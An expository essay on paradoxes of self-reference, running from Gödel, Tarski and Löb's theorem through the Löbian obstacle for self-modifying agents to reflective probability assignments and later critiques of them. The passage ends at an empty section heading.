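# Approximate Self-Knowledge as a Way Around the Paradoxes of Self-Reference

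## Why exact self-knowledge leads to paradox

Self-knowledge is an agent's ability to hold correct beliefs about its own beliefs. An agent needs some self-knowledge to plan, because its future actions depend on its future beliefs. Theorems that Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski and other logicians proved from the 1930s onwards limit how much self-knowledge a consistent reasoner can have. If an agent knows exactly what it believes and can express ordinary arithmetic, we can construct a sentence whose truth depends on the agent's belief in it, so that every possible belief is wrong. A bookmaker can turn this sentence into a bet that the agent is sure to lose.

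The contradiction depends on the agent's self-knowledge being exact. A probabilistic logic published in 2013 describes its own probabilities up to an arbitrarily small error, and several later constructions also avoid the paradox by making the agent's self-knowledge slightly imprecise. It is easiest to see why a small imprecision can be enough after reviewing the classical results on truth and proof.

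### Sentences as numbers

Statements of arithmetic are about numbers. Gödel gave every sentence a code number, so that a statement about numbers could also be about sentences. In a simple version of such a scheme, the symbol 0 has the number 1, the equals sign has 2 and the negation sign ¬ has 3. The code for a string is the product of successive primes, each raised to the number of the corresponding symbol. The sentence "0=0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 recovers the string. Its negation, "¬0=0", becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² × 7¹ = 4200. Negating a sentence therefore corresponds to an operation on numbers that takes 90 to 4200, and every other mechanical operation on text also corresponds to an operation on numbers. The details of the scheme do not matter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, so long as one can convert sentences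 to numbers and back mechanically.

A proof is a finite list of sentences, so it has a code number too, and a machine can check whether a given list is a valid proof. Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers, can therefore express the relation "x is the code of a proof of the sentence with code y". Logicians write □φ for the sentence "some number is the code of a PA proof of φ". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes □φ from the statement that PA proves φ. That statement is a claim a person makes about PA from outside, whereas □φ is an arithmetic sentence that can be a line in a PA proof.

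Whenever PA proves φ, it also proves □φ, because the proof of φ has a code number that a finite calculation can check. If PA fails to prove φ, it does not follow that PA proves ¬□φ, because no finite calculation can check and rule out infinitely many candidate proofs.

### The diagonal lemma

Self-reference comes from substituting a formula's own code number into the formula. The diagonal lemma, which Rudolf Carnap first published in general form in 1934, states that for any property A that the language can express, there is a sentence D such that the system proves "D if and only if the sentence with D's code number has property A". Raatikainen (2015), in *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, gives a proof that fits in a few lines:

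1. Let B(x) be the formula "if you take the formula with code x and put the numeral x in place of its variable, the resulting sentence has property A". Substitution is mechanical, so arithmetic can express this.
2. B(x) is itself a formula and has a code number. Call it k.
3. Let D be B(k), the sentence that results from putting k into B(x).
4. By the definition of B, the sentence D holds exactly when the result of putting k into the formula with code k has property A. The formula with code k is B(x), and the result of putting k into it is D. So D holds exactly when D has property A.

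People often describe D as a sentence that says of itself that it has the property. The encyclopedia entry on Gödel's theorems advises caution with that phrase, since the lemma establishes only that two sentences have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. The arguments below use only the sameness of truth value.

### Truth and exact knowledge of one's own theorems

Tarski's theorem follows almost at once. Suppose a consistent system had a formula True(x) that defined truth, meaning that for every sentence φ the system proved "True(φ) if and only if φ". Applying the diagonal lemma to the property of not being true gives a sentence L, the formal version of the ancient liar sentence, for which the system proves "L if and only if not True(L)". The definition of truth also gives "True(L) if and only if L". Together these make L equivalent to its own negation, so the system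 is inconsistent. A language with enough arithmetic therefore cannot define its own truth, and the definition has to come from a richer language outside it. Gödel had found a version of this in 1930, before Tarski, while trying to prove the consistency of mathematical analysis.

The liar paradox does not carry over to provability in PA. The sentence that is true exactly when PA does not prove it leads only to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that PA, if consistent, does not prove that sentence. There is no contradiction because when PA fails to prove a sentence, it does not prove that it fails. Suppose instead that a consistent system had a formula Bel(x) such that it proved Bel(φ) for every φ that it proves and "not Bel(φ)" for every φ that it does not. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence D equivalent to "not Bel(D)". If the system proves D, it proves both Bel(D) and "not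 Bel(D)", so it is inconsistent. If it does not prove D, it proves "not Bel(D)" and therefore D, which is a contradiction. Logicians use this argument to show that no algorithm decides which sentences are theorems of arithmetic. Applied to an agent whose beliefs are its theorems, the argument gives the paradox of exact self-knowledge, that a consistent agent of this kind cannot have a correct and complete account of what it believes.

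### Löb's theorem

A more modest kind of self-knowledge would be confidence in one's own reliability. Everything PA proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers, a property logicians call soundness. Each instance of soundness has the form "if φ is provable in PA, then φ", written □φ → φ. In 1955 Martin Löb published a proof that PA can prove such an instance only when it can already prove φ.

Löb proved his theorem in answer to a question Leon Henkin posed in 1952 about a sentence φ that is true exactly when PA proves it. Such a sentence could have been either true and provable or false and unprovable. PA proves □φ → φ by the construction of φ, so by Löb's theorem PA also proves φ.

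The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* derives the theorem from three facts about □. First, if PA proves φ, it also proves □φ. Second, PA proves that if "φ" and "if φ then ψ" are both provable, so is "ψ". Third, PA proves that if a sentence is provable, then it is provable that the sentence is provable.

1. Assume that PA proves □φ → φ.
2. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence B for which PA proves "B if and only if (□B → φ)".
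3. Reason inside PA and suppose that B has a proof. Then □B → φ has a proof as well, because PA proves it equivalent to B. Since B has a proof, □B has one too. Joining the two proofs gives a proof of φ. So PA proves □B → □φ.
4. Combining this with the assumption in step 1, PA proves □B → φ.
5. But □B → φ is equivalent to B, so PA proves B. It follows that PA proves □B, and then, from step 4, φ.

When φ is a plain falsehood such as 0=1, the sentence □φ → φ means that PA does not prove 0=1, and so that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies that if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves 0=1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

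### The Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem creates a practical difficulty for an agent that takes an action only if it can prove, in PA, that the action is safe. Suppose the agent considers building a successor that will follow the same rule with the same axioms, but will be faster and will face situations the agent cannot foresee. To approve the construction, the agent must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It knows that the successor will act only after proving that the action is safe, so it needs the implication from "PA proves that the action is safe" to "the action is safe", for actions it has not examined. By Löb's theorem, it can prove that implication only for actions whose safety it can already prove. It can therefore approve the successor's conclusions one at a time, by redoing the successor's work, but not in general. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019)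 describes this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, as a barrier to trusting reasoners more powerful than oneself. The argument above shows that an agent meets it even when the successor has exactly the same axioms.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named the problem and gave a reason for taking proof as the model. They argued that an AI system that rewrites itself many times should not run an independent risk of disaster at each rewrite, since even a 1% risk per step leaves only about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred steps. Proofs from true axioms add no such risk. They conceded that their setting is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", but defended it by arguing that someone who cannot describe a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power is confused about the game and is unlikely to build a good player with limited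 power. A critic in the discussion of their draft replied that the proof-based agent is one of a vast number of possible models, and that there is little reason to expect real systems to resemble it. The disagreement is about how much the theorem matters outside this model, not whether it is correct.

Several answers have been proposed, and one starting point is to replace proof with probability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong did not prove that probabilistic agents can trust their successors. Using probability also does not by itself remove the other difficulty, the liar paradox, which has a version for agents with degrees of belief.

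### The threshold liar

Let P be the agent's probability assignment as an outsider sees it, and let Pr be the symbol for P in the agent's own language. Fix a number p above 0 and no greater than 1. The language can express "having a probability below p", so the diagonal lemma provides a sentence G, the threshold liar, that is true exactly when Pr(G) is below p. Suppose the agent knows its own probabilities exactly, meaning that whenever P(G) = x, it is certain that Pr(G) = x. The agent can also prove the equivalence that defines G, so it is certain of that equivalence too.

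Suppose an agent knows its own probabilities exactly, and let G be the sentence "Pr(G) is below p", where p is above 0 and at most 1. Let x be the probability the agent assigns to G. If x is below p, the agent is certain that Pr(G) is below p, so it is certain of G and x must be 1, which is not below p. If x is p or more, the agent is certain that Pr(G) is not below p, so it is certain that G is false and x must be 0, which is below p. Therefore no value of x is consistent.

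In betting terms, with p = 0.8, the agent must post a price x at which it will either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if G is true. At 70 cents, the ticket is certain to pay, so a bookmaker buys it and makes 30 cents. At 85 cents, the ticket is certain to be worthless, so the bookmaker sells it to the agent and keeps the 85 cents. The agent loses more than 20 cents at any price below 80 cents, and at least 80 cents at any price of 80 cents or more. More evidence or longer thought would not help, because whether G is true depends on the price the agent posts.

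### Replacing the jump by a ramp

Let f(x) be the probability that G deserves when the agent's own probability for G is x. With exact self-knowledge, f is 1 for every x below p and 0 from p on. A consistent belief is a value x with f(x) = x, called a fixed point of f, which remains correct once the agent holds it. On a graph, the fixed points are where the curve of f meets the diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The threshold liar's curve is above the diagonal until x reaches p, where it jumps below the diagonal and stays there, so the two never meet.

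Now let the agent consult its own probability through a slightly faulty instrument. The instrument shows x plus an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and +ε, and the new G is true when the reading is below p. If x is less than p−ε, every possible reading is below p and f(x) is 1. If x is more than p+ε, no reading is below p and f(x) is 0. In between, the chance of a reading below p falls in a straight line:

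f(x) = (p + ε − x) / 2ε

Setting f(x) equal to x and solving gives exactly one consistent value:

x = (p + ε) / (1 + 2ε)

The number ε is the precision parameter of this small model, the quantity that limits how exactly the agent knows itself. For p = 0.8 the results are:

| ε | The ramp runs from | to | Consistent x | Distance below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7500 | 0.0500 |
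| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.7727 | 0.0273 |
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.7941 | 0.0059 |
| 0.001 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.7994 | 0.0006 |

At ε = 0.05, the agent assigns G a probability of about 0.773, and the reading falls below 0.8 about 77.3% of the time. A fair price for the ticket is therefore 77.3 cents, and the bookmaker can no longer guarantee a profit. At ε = 0.01, the probability is 0.794. A solution exists for any ε above 0, however small, and it approaches 0.8 as ε shrinks, but there is no solution at ε = 0.

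This leaves the agent less certain about its own probabilities than an outsider would be. An outsider who sees x = 0.773 knows that it is below 0.8, but the agent can assign only 77.3% probability to its reading coming out below 0.8. The doubt remains even with a better instrument. At ε = 0.01 the agent's confidence is 79.4%, and it tends to 80% as the instrument improves further. Improving the instrument does narrow the range of probabilities over which the agent is in doubt about which side of the threshold it is on. The faulty instrument must also be the agent's only access to its own probabilities. If the agent's language also had an exact symbol for them, the diagonal lemma would produce the original liar from that symbol.

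### When a consistent belief must exist

The ramp works because it is continuous, meaning that a small change in x makes only a small change in f(x). Any continuous function from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself has a fixed point. At x = 0, f(x) cannot be less than x, and at x = 1 it cannot be more, so the difference f(x) − x starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. Because this difference is also continuous, it must equal zero at some x in the interval, and that x is a fixed point.

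An agent has beliefs about many sentences at once, and these sentences may refer to one another. Let A be true exactly when Pr(B) is below ½, and let B be true exactly when Pr(A) is at least ½. Neither sentence mentions itself, yet an agent with exact self-knowledge cannot give them consistent probabilities. If it gives A at least ½, it is certain of B, so A is false. If it gives A less than ½, it is certain that B is false, so A is true. The probability each sentence should have jumps between 0 and 1 as the other's probability crosses ½. If continuous ramps replace these jumps, giving each sentence probability ½ is consistent. L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem covers such continuous cases, since it guarantees that every continuous map of a solid square, cube or higher-dimensional cube to itself has a fixed point.

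Shizuo Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's to responses that allow a set of values at each point. It guarantees a point that belongs to its own set if two conditions hold. Each set must be non-empty and without gaps, and if a sequence of points and a sequence of values allowed at them both converge, the limiting value must be allowed at the limiting point. The threshold liar meets these conditions if we allow only the value 1 when x is below p, only 0 when x is above p, and anything from 0 to 1 when x is exactly p. This fills in the jump with a vertical line, which the diagonal crosses at x = p. An agent that gives G a probability of exactly 0.8 is then consistent, provided that the question "is my probability below 0.8?" has no fixed answer at that point. For example, a device could answer it at random, with "yes" 80% of the time.

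The theorems guarantee that a consistent belief exists, but not that it is unique, and they do not provide a way to find it. The reversed liar, which is true when the reading is p or more, has three consistent values when p = 0.8 and ε = 0.05: 0, about 0.833 and 1. With the same p and ε, the threshold liar has a consistent value less than 0.003 from 0.77. But an agent that starts at 0.77 and repeatedly replaces its belief with the response to it moves to 0.80, 0.50, 1 and 0, then keeps alternating between 1 and 0. A discontinuous response removes the guarantee of a fixed point, but one may still exist. The reversed liar with exact self-knowledge has fixed points at 0 and 1.

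Limiting the length of proofs is a different kind of restriction from the ramp, because it smooths nothing at the boundary. The formula □ₖφ means "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", and for any particular k this is either true or false. A version of Löb's theorem still holds for reasoners with bounded resources, as Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, but the length of a proof now matters. Levine lists as an open question how much longer the proof of Löb's conclusion must be than the proof of its premise.

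## A probability assignment that describes itself up to an arbitrarily small error

The agent in the ramp example has a faulty instrument, so it knows its own probabilities only to within a fixed error ε. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász circulated a draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, that removes the fixed error. They proved that an agent can assign a probability to every sentence of its language, including sentences about those same probabilities, and can know each probability to within any margin above zero. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI, released the draft in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* and called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

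The result came out of a workshop. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Yudkowsky recalled that the group spent a week proving that successive versions of Christiano's idea could not work. A version that seemed to work emerged a day after the workshop was supposed to end.

### Coherence

Let T be a consistent theory, such as PA, in a language L that has names for the rational numbers, and let L′ be L with the symbol Pr added. The assignment P gives a number to every sentence of L′, but the axioms of T are in L, so they do not mention Pr.

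P must also obey the laws of probability, which rules out one suggestion from a reader of the announcement, to give 1 to every provable sentence, 0 to every refutable one and ½ to the rest. Another reader gave a counterexample using three statements of set theory: that the axiom of choice is false, that it is true and the continuum hypothesis is false, and that both are true. Exactly one of these must be true, so their probabilities must add up to 1. But the usual axioms without choice settle none of them, so each would get ½.

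The draft excludes such assignments by requiring P to be coherent. P is coherent if there is a probability measure over complete, consistent theories such that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the total probability of the theories that contain φ. For each sentence, a complete theory contains either it or its negation, so the theory fully describes one way things could be. P must also give probability 1 to the axioms of T.

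The draft characterises coherence by three conditions:

- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for all φ and ψ
- P(φ) = 1 if φ is a logical truth
- P(φ) = 0 if φ is a contradiction

Readers of *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, an exposition of the draft, noticed that these conditions do not force logically equivalent sentences to have equal probabilities. With that requirement added, the third condition follows from the other two, and we can recover the measure by building a theory at random. We go through a list of all sentences. Whenever the choices so far leave a sentence undecided, we add either the sentence or its negation, choosing the sentence with the probability that P gives it conditional on those choices. As the theory grows, the conditional probability of a given sentence φ changes, but its average over the possible outcomes stays at P(φ). The conditional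 probability ends at 1 if the theory contains φ and at 0 if it doesn't, so the chance that the finished theory contains φ is P(φ).

### The exact principle fails

Coherence does not make Pr refer to P. A coherent assignment can have P(φ) = 1 and also give probability 0 to the sentence "Pr(φ) = 1". An obvious remedy is to require, for every sentence φ of L′ and all rational numbers a and b:

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1

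No coherent assignment meets this requirement. Let G be the threshold liar with p = 1, which is true exactly when Pr(G) is below 1. By the principle with a = −1 and b = 2, the agent is certain that Pr(G) is above −1. So by the principle with a = −1 and b = 1, P(G) is below 1 if and only if the agent is certain that Pr(G) is below 1, which is the same as being certain of G. P(G) is therefore below 1 if and only if it equals 1, which is impossible.

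The threshold of 1 matters here, because for smaller p the two-way principle does not rule out P(G) = p. A stronger requirement, considered in Campbell-Moore's *Self-Referential Probability* (2016), does rule it out. The agent must be certain that Pr(φ) is at least r whenever P(φ) is at least r, and certain that Pr(φ) is not at least r whenever P(φ) is less than r. With r = ½, the liar paradox returns in the same form as for exact self-knowledge.

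### Reflection on open intervals

Christiano and his co-authors kept only one direction of the requirement, now called the outer reflection principle:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1

The numbers a and b can lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so the principle also covers sentences with probability 0 or 1. If P(φ) = 1, for example, the agent is certain that Pr(φ) lies between 0.99 and 2.

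A converse follows, with closed intervals in place of open ones:

if P(a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b

To see why, suppose P(φ) were below a. It would then lie between −1 and a, so the agent would be certain that Pr(φ) is below a and would give probability 0 to its lying between a and b. The same argument works if P(φ) is above b. An agent with P(φ) = 0.6 is therefore certain that Pr(φ) is between 0.599 and 0.601, and gives probability 0 to its being 0.61 or more. But the outer principle does not apply to an interval with 0.6 as an endpoint.

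### The threshold liar gets probability p

Let G be the threshold liar for any rational p above 0 and at most 1. The agent can prove that G is equivalent to "Pr(G) is below p", so by coherence the two sentences have the same probability.

1. Suppose P(G) is below p. By the outer principle, the agent is certain that Pr(G) is below p, so P(G) = 1. This contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose P(G) is above p. The agent is then certain that Pr(G) is above p, so P(G) = 0. This is also a contradiction.
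3. Suppose P(G) = p. The principle now applies only to intervals that have p strictly inside them. It makes the agent certain that Pr(G) is within 0.01 of p, within 0.0001 of p, and so on, but never that Pr(G) is on one particular side of p. No contradiction follows.

So P(G) must be p. The agent cannot be certain that Pr(G) equals p, because it would then be certain that G is false. For p = 0.8, it has these beliefs:

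| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| Pr(G) is between 0.79 and 0.81 | 1 |
| Pr(G) is between 0.7999 and 0.8001 | 1 |
| Pr(G) is below 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pr(G) is 0.8 or more | 0.2 |
| Pr(G) is 0.8001 or more | 0 |

These are the values that the ramp example approaches as ε shrinks to 0. Unlike in the ramp example, however, no random reading here makes G true as often as the agent expects. If we take Pr(G) to be exactly P(G), then G is false, since 0.8 is not below 0.8. A bookmaker who settled bets using this exact value could sell the agent a ticket on G for 80 cents and always keep the money. The construction removes the logical contradiction but does not protect the agent from someone who can inspect P exactly and settle the bet accordingly.

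### Why such an assignment exists

It remains to show that a single assignment can satisfy the principle for every sentence of L′ at once. The proof uses Kakutani's theorem, with whole assignments in place of single numbers.

For any coherent assignment P, let R(P) be the set of all sentences "a < Pr(φ) < b" for which P(φ) is between a and b. These sentences describe P. Let f(P) be the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to everything in R(P). An assignment in f(P) describes P correctly, though it may differ from P. If P belongs to f(P), it describes itself correctly, which is the outer reflection principle. The proof checks that f meets the conditions for Kakutani's theorem.

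1. The coherent assignments form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of two of them is also coherent. The set is compact as well: every sequence of coherent assignments has a subsequence that converges, sentence by sentence, to a coherent assignment. It is not empty, because T has at least one complete, consistent extension, and we can give probability 1 to everything in that extension.
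2. For each P, the set f(P) is not empty. Any finite part of R(P) only requires that finitely many values of Pr lie in certain open intervals, and T places no restriction on Pr. So T is consistent with every finite part of R(P), and therefore with all of it. Any complete extension of T and R(P) provides a member of f(P).
3. Each f(P) is convex, since if two assignments are both certain of a sentence, so is any average of them.
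4. Suppose P₁, P₂, … converge to P, and Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, with each Qₙ in f(Pₙ). Then Q is in f(P). If P(φ) is strictly between a and b, so is Pₙ(φ) for all large n. For those n, Qₙ gives probability 1 to "a < Pr(φ) < b", and so does the limit Q.

Kakutani's theorem then gives a P that belongs to f(P). The original theorem covers only spaces with finitely many dimensions, but this space has one dimension for each of the infinitely many sentences of L′. Readers pointed out that the proof therefore needs a later generalisation to infinitely many dimensions.

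The fourth step depends on the intervals being open. If Pₙ(φ) is p + 1/n, for example, it approaches p but always stays above it. A principle with closed intervals would then require certainty that Pr(φ) is at most p in the limit but at no earlier stage. When a reader asked about closed intervals, one of the draft's authors replied that the group had tried them "a fair bit, no luck so far". The threshold liar rules out even a one-way principle with closed intervals, because an agent with P(G) = p would be certain that Pr(G) is at least p, and hence that G is false.

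### A missing prime mark

The first version of the draft omitted a prime mark, so its main theorem covered only the sentences φ of L. A reader objected that this made the theorem trivial. Sentences of L don't contain Pr, so one could choose a complete extension of T, give its sentences probability 1 and their negations 0, and let Pr have the same values. Liar sentences posed no problem because they all contain Pr, and so the theorem didn't cover them.

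One of the authors confirmed the misprint and replied that the proof itself covers all of L′. No assignment for L′ can use only the values 0 and 1, because the threshold liar with p = ½ must have probability ½. Another reader noticed that the theorem does not allow T's axioms to use Pr. In set theory, for instance, one could not form a set by a condition that mentions Pr. The authors agreed that the theorem extends to theories that use Pr, as long as they are consistent with R(P) for every coherent P.

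### Certainty of things that are false

The threshold liar with p = 1 has probability 1, so the agent is certain that Pr(G) is below 1. This is false as a statement about P, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in the discussion. One of the authors agreed and replied that P can be wrong about itself by an infinitesimal amount, so one should not expect it to be right about exact values.

"Infinitesimal" is meant literally here. The agent is certain that Pr(G) is below 1 but above 0.9, 0.99 and every other ordinary number less than 1. No ordinary number fits this description, so theories that contain all these sentences describe nonstandard number systems, which satisfy the axioms of T but also include infinitely large numbers and their reciprocals. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* gives a proof by Benya Fallenstein that a coherent P with the outer reflection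 property gives probability 0 to every set of theories that describe the ordinary natural numbers. The proof uses the infinitely many sentences "Pr(G) is above 1 − 1/n". Each has probability 1, so all of them hold together with probability 1, because a probability measure is countably additive. If we require additivity only for finitely many cases at a time, a measure with the same probabilities can be concentrated on theories that describe the ordinary numbers.

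The draft concludes that Tarski's theorem depends on demanding perfect precision, and that allowing an infinitesimal error is enough to escape the liar paradox. Fallenstein's result limits that claim considerably, because Tarski was concerned with truth about the ordinary numbers and the agent is certain that it is not dealing with them.

The agent also cannot settle on any single complete theory. A reader of the announcement gave an argument for this. Take any sentence φ with positive probability, choose p between one third and two thirds of P(φ), and let ψ be the sentence "φ is true, and Pr(φ and ψ) is below p". By the reasoning for the threshold liar, P(φ and ψ) is exactly p, so ψ divides φ into two parts, each with less than two thirds of its probability. Each part can be divided again in the same way, and after ten rounds no part has a probability above 1.8%. A complete theory lies in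 one part after every round, and the rounds can continue indefinitely, so its probability is 0.

### No algorithm and no preferred assignment

The existence proof gives no method for computing P, and no such method can exist, because coherence alone makes P uncomputable. Suppose a program could compute P(φ) to any desired precision. For each φ, we could run it until it ruled out either 0 or 1 as the value of P(φ). If it ruled out 0, φ would not be refutable, and if it ruled out 1, φ would not be provable. The program would therefore separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones, which no algorithm can do. Later work accepts some logical inconsistency at any finite time. Christiano proposed a tractable algorithm of this kind, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2014), and the prices in *Logical Induction* (2016) become coherent only in the limit.

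*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* improves on this result by allowing a more powerful machine. It constructs an assignment that a machine could compute with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program eventually stops. An ordinary formula defines this assignment, replacing the added symbol Pr, and the assignment is accurate about the probabilities that the formula defines. The procedure first searches for a proof in T that it will not behave in some particular way, and if it finds one, it behaves in that way. So if T is consistent, T contains no such proof. This keeps T compatible with every description in the fixed-point argument, but it also means the agent can prove very little about its own probabilities.

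Even if a formula of arithmetic defined P, it would not define truth. By contrast, a probability concentrated on the ordinary natural numbers would give 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one, so a formula of arithmetic that defined it would also define truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves an impossibility theorem of this kind for probabilities that fix the arithmetical part of the language in its standard meaning.

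P is also not unique. Let H be true exactly when Pr(H) is above ½. The existence proof still works if we start with only the coherent assignments that give H probability 1, because any assignment that correctly describes one of them also gives H probability 1. The same argument works for probability 0, so one self-describing assignment gives H probability 1 and another gives it probability 0. The average of the two gives H probability ½ but gives equal chances to Pr(H) being near 0 and near 1, so it does not describe itself. We can pick one assignment by an arbitrary rule, such as preferring the lowest probability for the first sentence on a list, then the lowest for the second, and so on, but such a rule gives no reason to believe or disbelieve H.

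The choice of assignment can cost an agent money. A reader of the announcement considered a choice between $5 and a gamble that pays $10 unless G is true, where G is the threshold liar with p = 0.1. The gamble is worth $9. Yet there seems to be an acceptable P on which the agent is certain to take the $5. The probability of gambling is then 0, but Pr can still give it an infinitesimal probability, and G can be more likely than not conditional on gambling. The gamble then appears to be worth less than $5, so the agent takes the $5, as it expected to. Another participant had found similar problems and concluded that the reflection principle is too weak to constrain beliefs about actions the agent does not take.

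### A comparison with partial theories of truth

The draft contrasts probability with two older responses to the liar. The first, Tarski's, is to speak about the truth of each language only in a richer one. The second is to leave some sentences neither true nor false. The authors found the second unsatisfying because a great many harmless sentences about self-reference also end up without a truth value, and which ones do cannot be tested within the language. Their proposal gives every sentence a probability and treats the liar as uncertain.

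Abram Demski doubted that this was much of an advance. Tarski's equivalence, "A is true if and only if A", consists of two implications, and many existing theories of truth avoid paradox by keeping only one. Theories that keep "if A, then A is true" tend to count too much as true, including some sentences together with their negations. Theories that keep "if A is true, then A" tend to count too little as true, so that for some sentences neither the sentence nor its negation is true. Because the new principle is also a one-way implication, it seemed to Demski to belong with the theories that count too much as true. Without some implication in the other direction, it was unclear how useful the agent's certainty about Pr was. Demski asked whether one could satisfy the principle trivially by giving probability 1 to every statement about Pr.

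One of the authors replied that coherence forbids this. Pr(φ) has a single value in each theory, so the agent cannot be certain both that it is above ½ and that it is below ½. The author also pointed to the converse with closed intervals, which supplies the missing implication except at the endpoints. Demski then tried to prove a converse with open intervals, but the proof also failed at the endpoints. It had to fail because, in the threshold liar with p = 1, the agent is certain that Pr(G) is below 1 although P(G) is 1.

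The two sides ended close to agreement. The agent accepts slightly too many strict inequalities, as with that liar, and slightly too few non-strict ones. When p is 0.8, for instance, "Pr(G) is 0.8 or more" is true of P but has probability only 0.2. Both errors are infinitesimal. The author compared this to programming, where programmers avoid relying on exact comparisons between rounded numbers. This seems a good answer to Demski's original worry, because a theory that kept only half of Tarski's equivalence would have no converse correct to within any margin. Another reader would have been happier with the small error if someone had shown that it was unavoidable. The liar arguments rule out the two most natural improvements, a two-way principle and closed intervals, but not every possible one.

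*Infinitesimally False*, a later essay Demski co-wrote, uses infinitesimals with degrees of truth instead of probabilities. It starts from Łukasiewicz logic, in which sentences have degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and the liar sentence has degree ½. The degree of a compound sentence depends only on the degrees of its parts, which isn't true of probabilities. If G has probability ½, so does "not G", but "G and G" has probability ½ while "G and not G" has probability 0. In 1994 Greg Restall proved that adding a truth predicate and quantifiers to this logic leads to a new paradox, in which a sentence's degree of truth can be neither 1 nor any real number below 1. The essay proposes giving Restall's sentence a degree infinitesimally below 1. It leaves open whether the resulting theory can express its own truth, or only the truth of smaller theories of the same kind.

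## What happens when the assignment must assert its own accuracy

The outer reflection principle is true of the agent that Christiano and his co-authors constructed. An outsider can see that, for every sentence, the agent's beliefs about Pr match P to within any margin. But the agent itself might not believe that they always match, and it would need that general belief to rely on its own judgement about questions it has not yet considered.

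The inner reflection principle states the general claim in the agent's own language:

for all φ, a and b, if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1

An assignment satisfies the inner principle if it gives this sentence probability 1. To draw conclusions from the principle, the agent must also believe that it is coherent, meaning that Pr obeys the laws of probability and gives probability 1 to the axioms of T. The language can also express this coherence condition.

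### No coherent assignment satisfies both principles

Suppose a coherent agent satisfies the outer principle and is certain of both the inner principle and its own coherence. Let G be the threshold liar with p = 1, which is true exactly when Pr(G) is below 1.

1. The outer principle forces P(G) = 1, since with any lower value the agent would be certain that Pr(G) is below 1, and so certain of G.
2. Since the agent is certain of G, it is certain that Pr(G) is below 1.
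3. The agent can also repeat the reasoning of step 1 about Pr. If Pr(G) were below 1, the inner principle would give "Pr(G) is below 1" probability 1. That sentence is provably equivalent to G, so by coherence Pr(G) would be 1. The agent is therefore certain that Pr(G) = 1.
4. Steps 2 and 3 make the agent certain of two incompatible statements, so it is not coherent.

An outsider can safely go through step 1, because concluding that P(G) = 1 doesn't affect what the agent believes. When the agent reaches the same conclusion about Pr, it refutes G.

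### Each principle is possible without the other

An agent that satisfies the outer principle can be certain of its own coherence. The existence proof for the outer principle still works if T has axioms that mention Pr, as long as they are consistent with R(P), the set of sentences that describe P, for every coherent P. Let T be PA plus the axiom "Pr is coherent". If we read Pr as any coherent P, the axiom and all of R(P) are true. We cannot add the inner principle this way, because under the same reading it is false for many coherent assignments.

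An assignment can satisfy the inner principle without having the outer property. Let P₀ be an assignment that has the outer property, and let Pr mean P₀. Let P give probability 1 to every sentence that is true under this reading and 0 to every sentence that is false. P is coherent, and it gives the inner principle probability 1 because the principle is true of P₀. But Pr refers to P₀, not to P. Since P₀(G) = 1, the sentence "Pr(G) is below 1" is false under this reading, so P(G) = 0. An agent with assignment P is therefore certain that it is certain of G, yet it gives G probability 0.

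It is also certain of the inner principle without believing that it is. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, studied what happens when an agent has both beliefs. Their basic theory contains arithmetic, the laws of probability for a symbol Pr, and a rule that if the theory proves φ, it also proves Pr(φ) = 1. The rule covers any axioms one adds. Suppose we add part of the inner principle:

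if Pr(φ) < 1, then Pr("Pr(φ) < 1") = 1

The reasoning of step 3 above shows that the theory proves Pr(G) = 1 and so refutes G. The rule then gives Pr(G) = 0, so the theory is inconsistent. This argument does not use the outer principle. The axiom "if Pr(φ) = 1, then Pr("Pr(φ) = 1") = 1" also leads to a contradiction. However, an agent can consistently hold the converse, that if it is certain that it is certain of φ, then it is certain of φ. The consistency proof uses an assignment whose only values are 0, ½ and 1.

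Despite these results, the forbidden principles may still be true of some agents. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that a model of their theory might satisfy the principles, since the contradiction arises only when the rule applies to them as axioms. So an agent may always be certain of its own certainties, as long as this fact is not one of its axioms. Cieśliński and colleagues think their findings fit a view that the philosopher Timothy Williamson holds on other grounds, that being in a mental state doesn't guarantee being in a position to know that one is in it.

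### Even a small probability is too much

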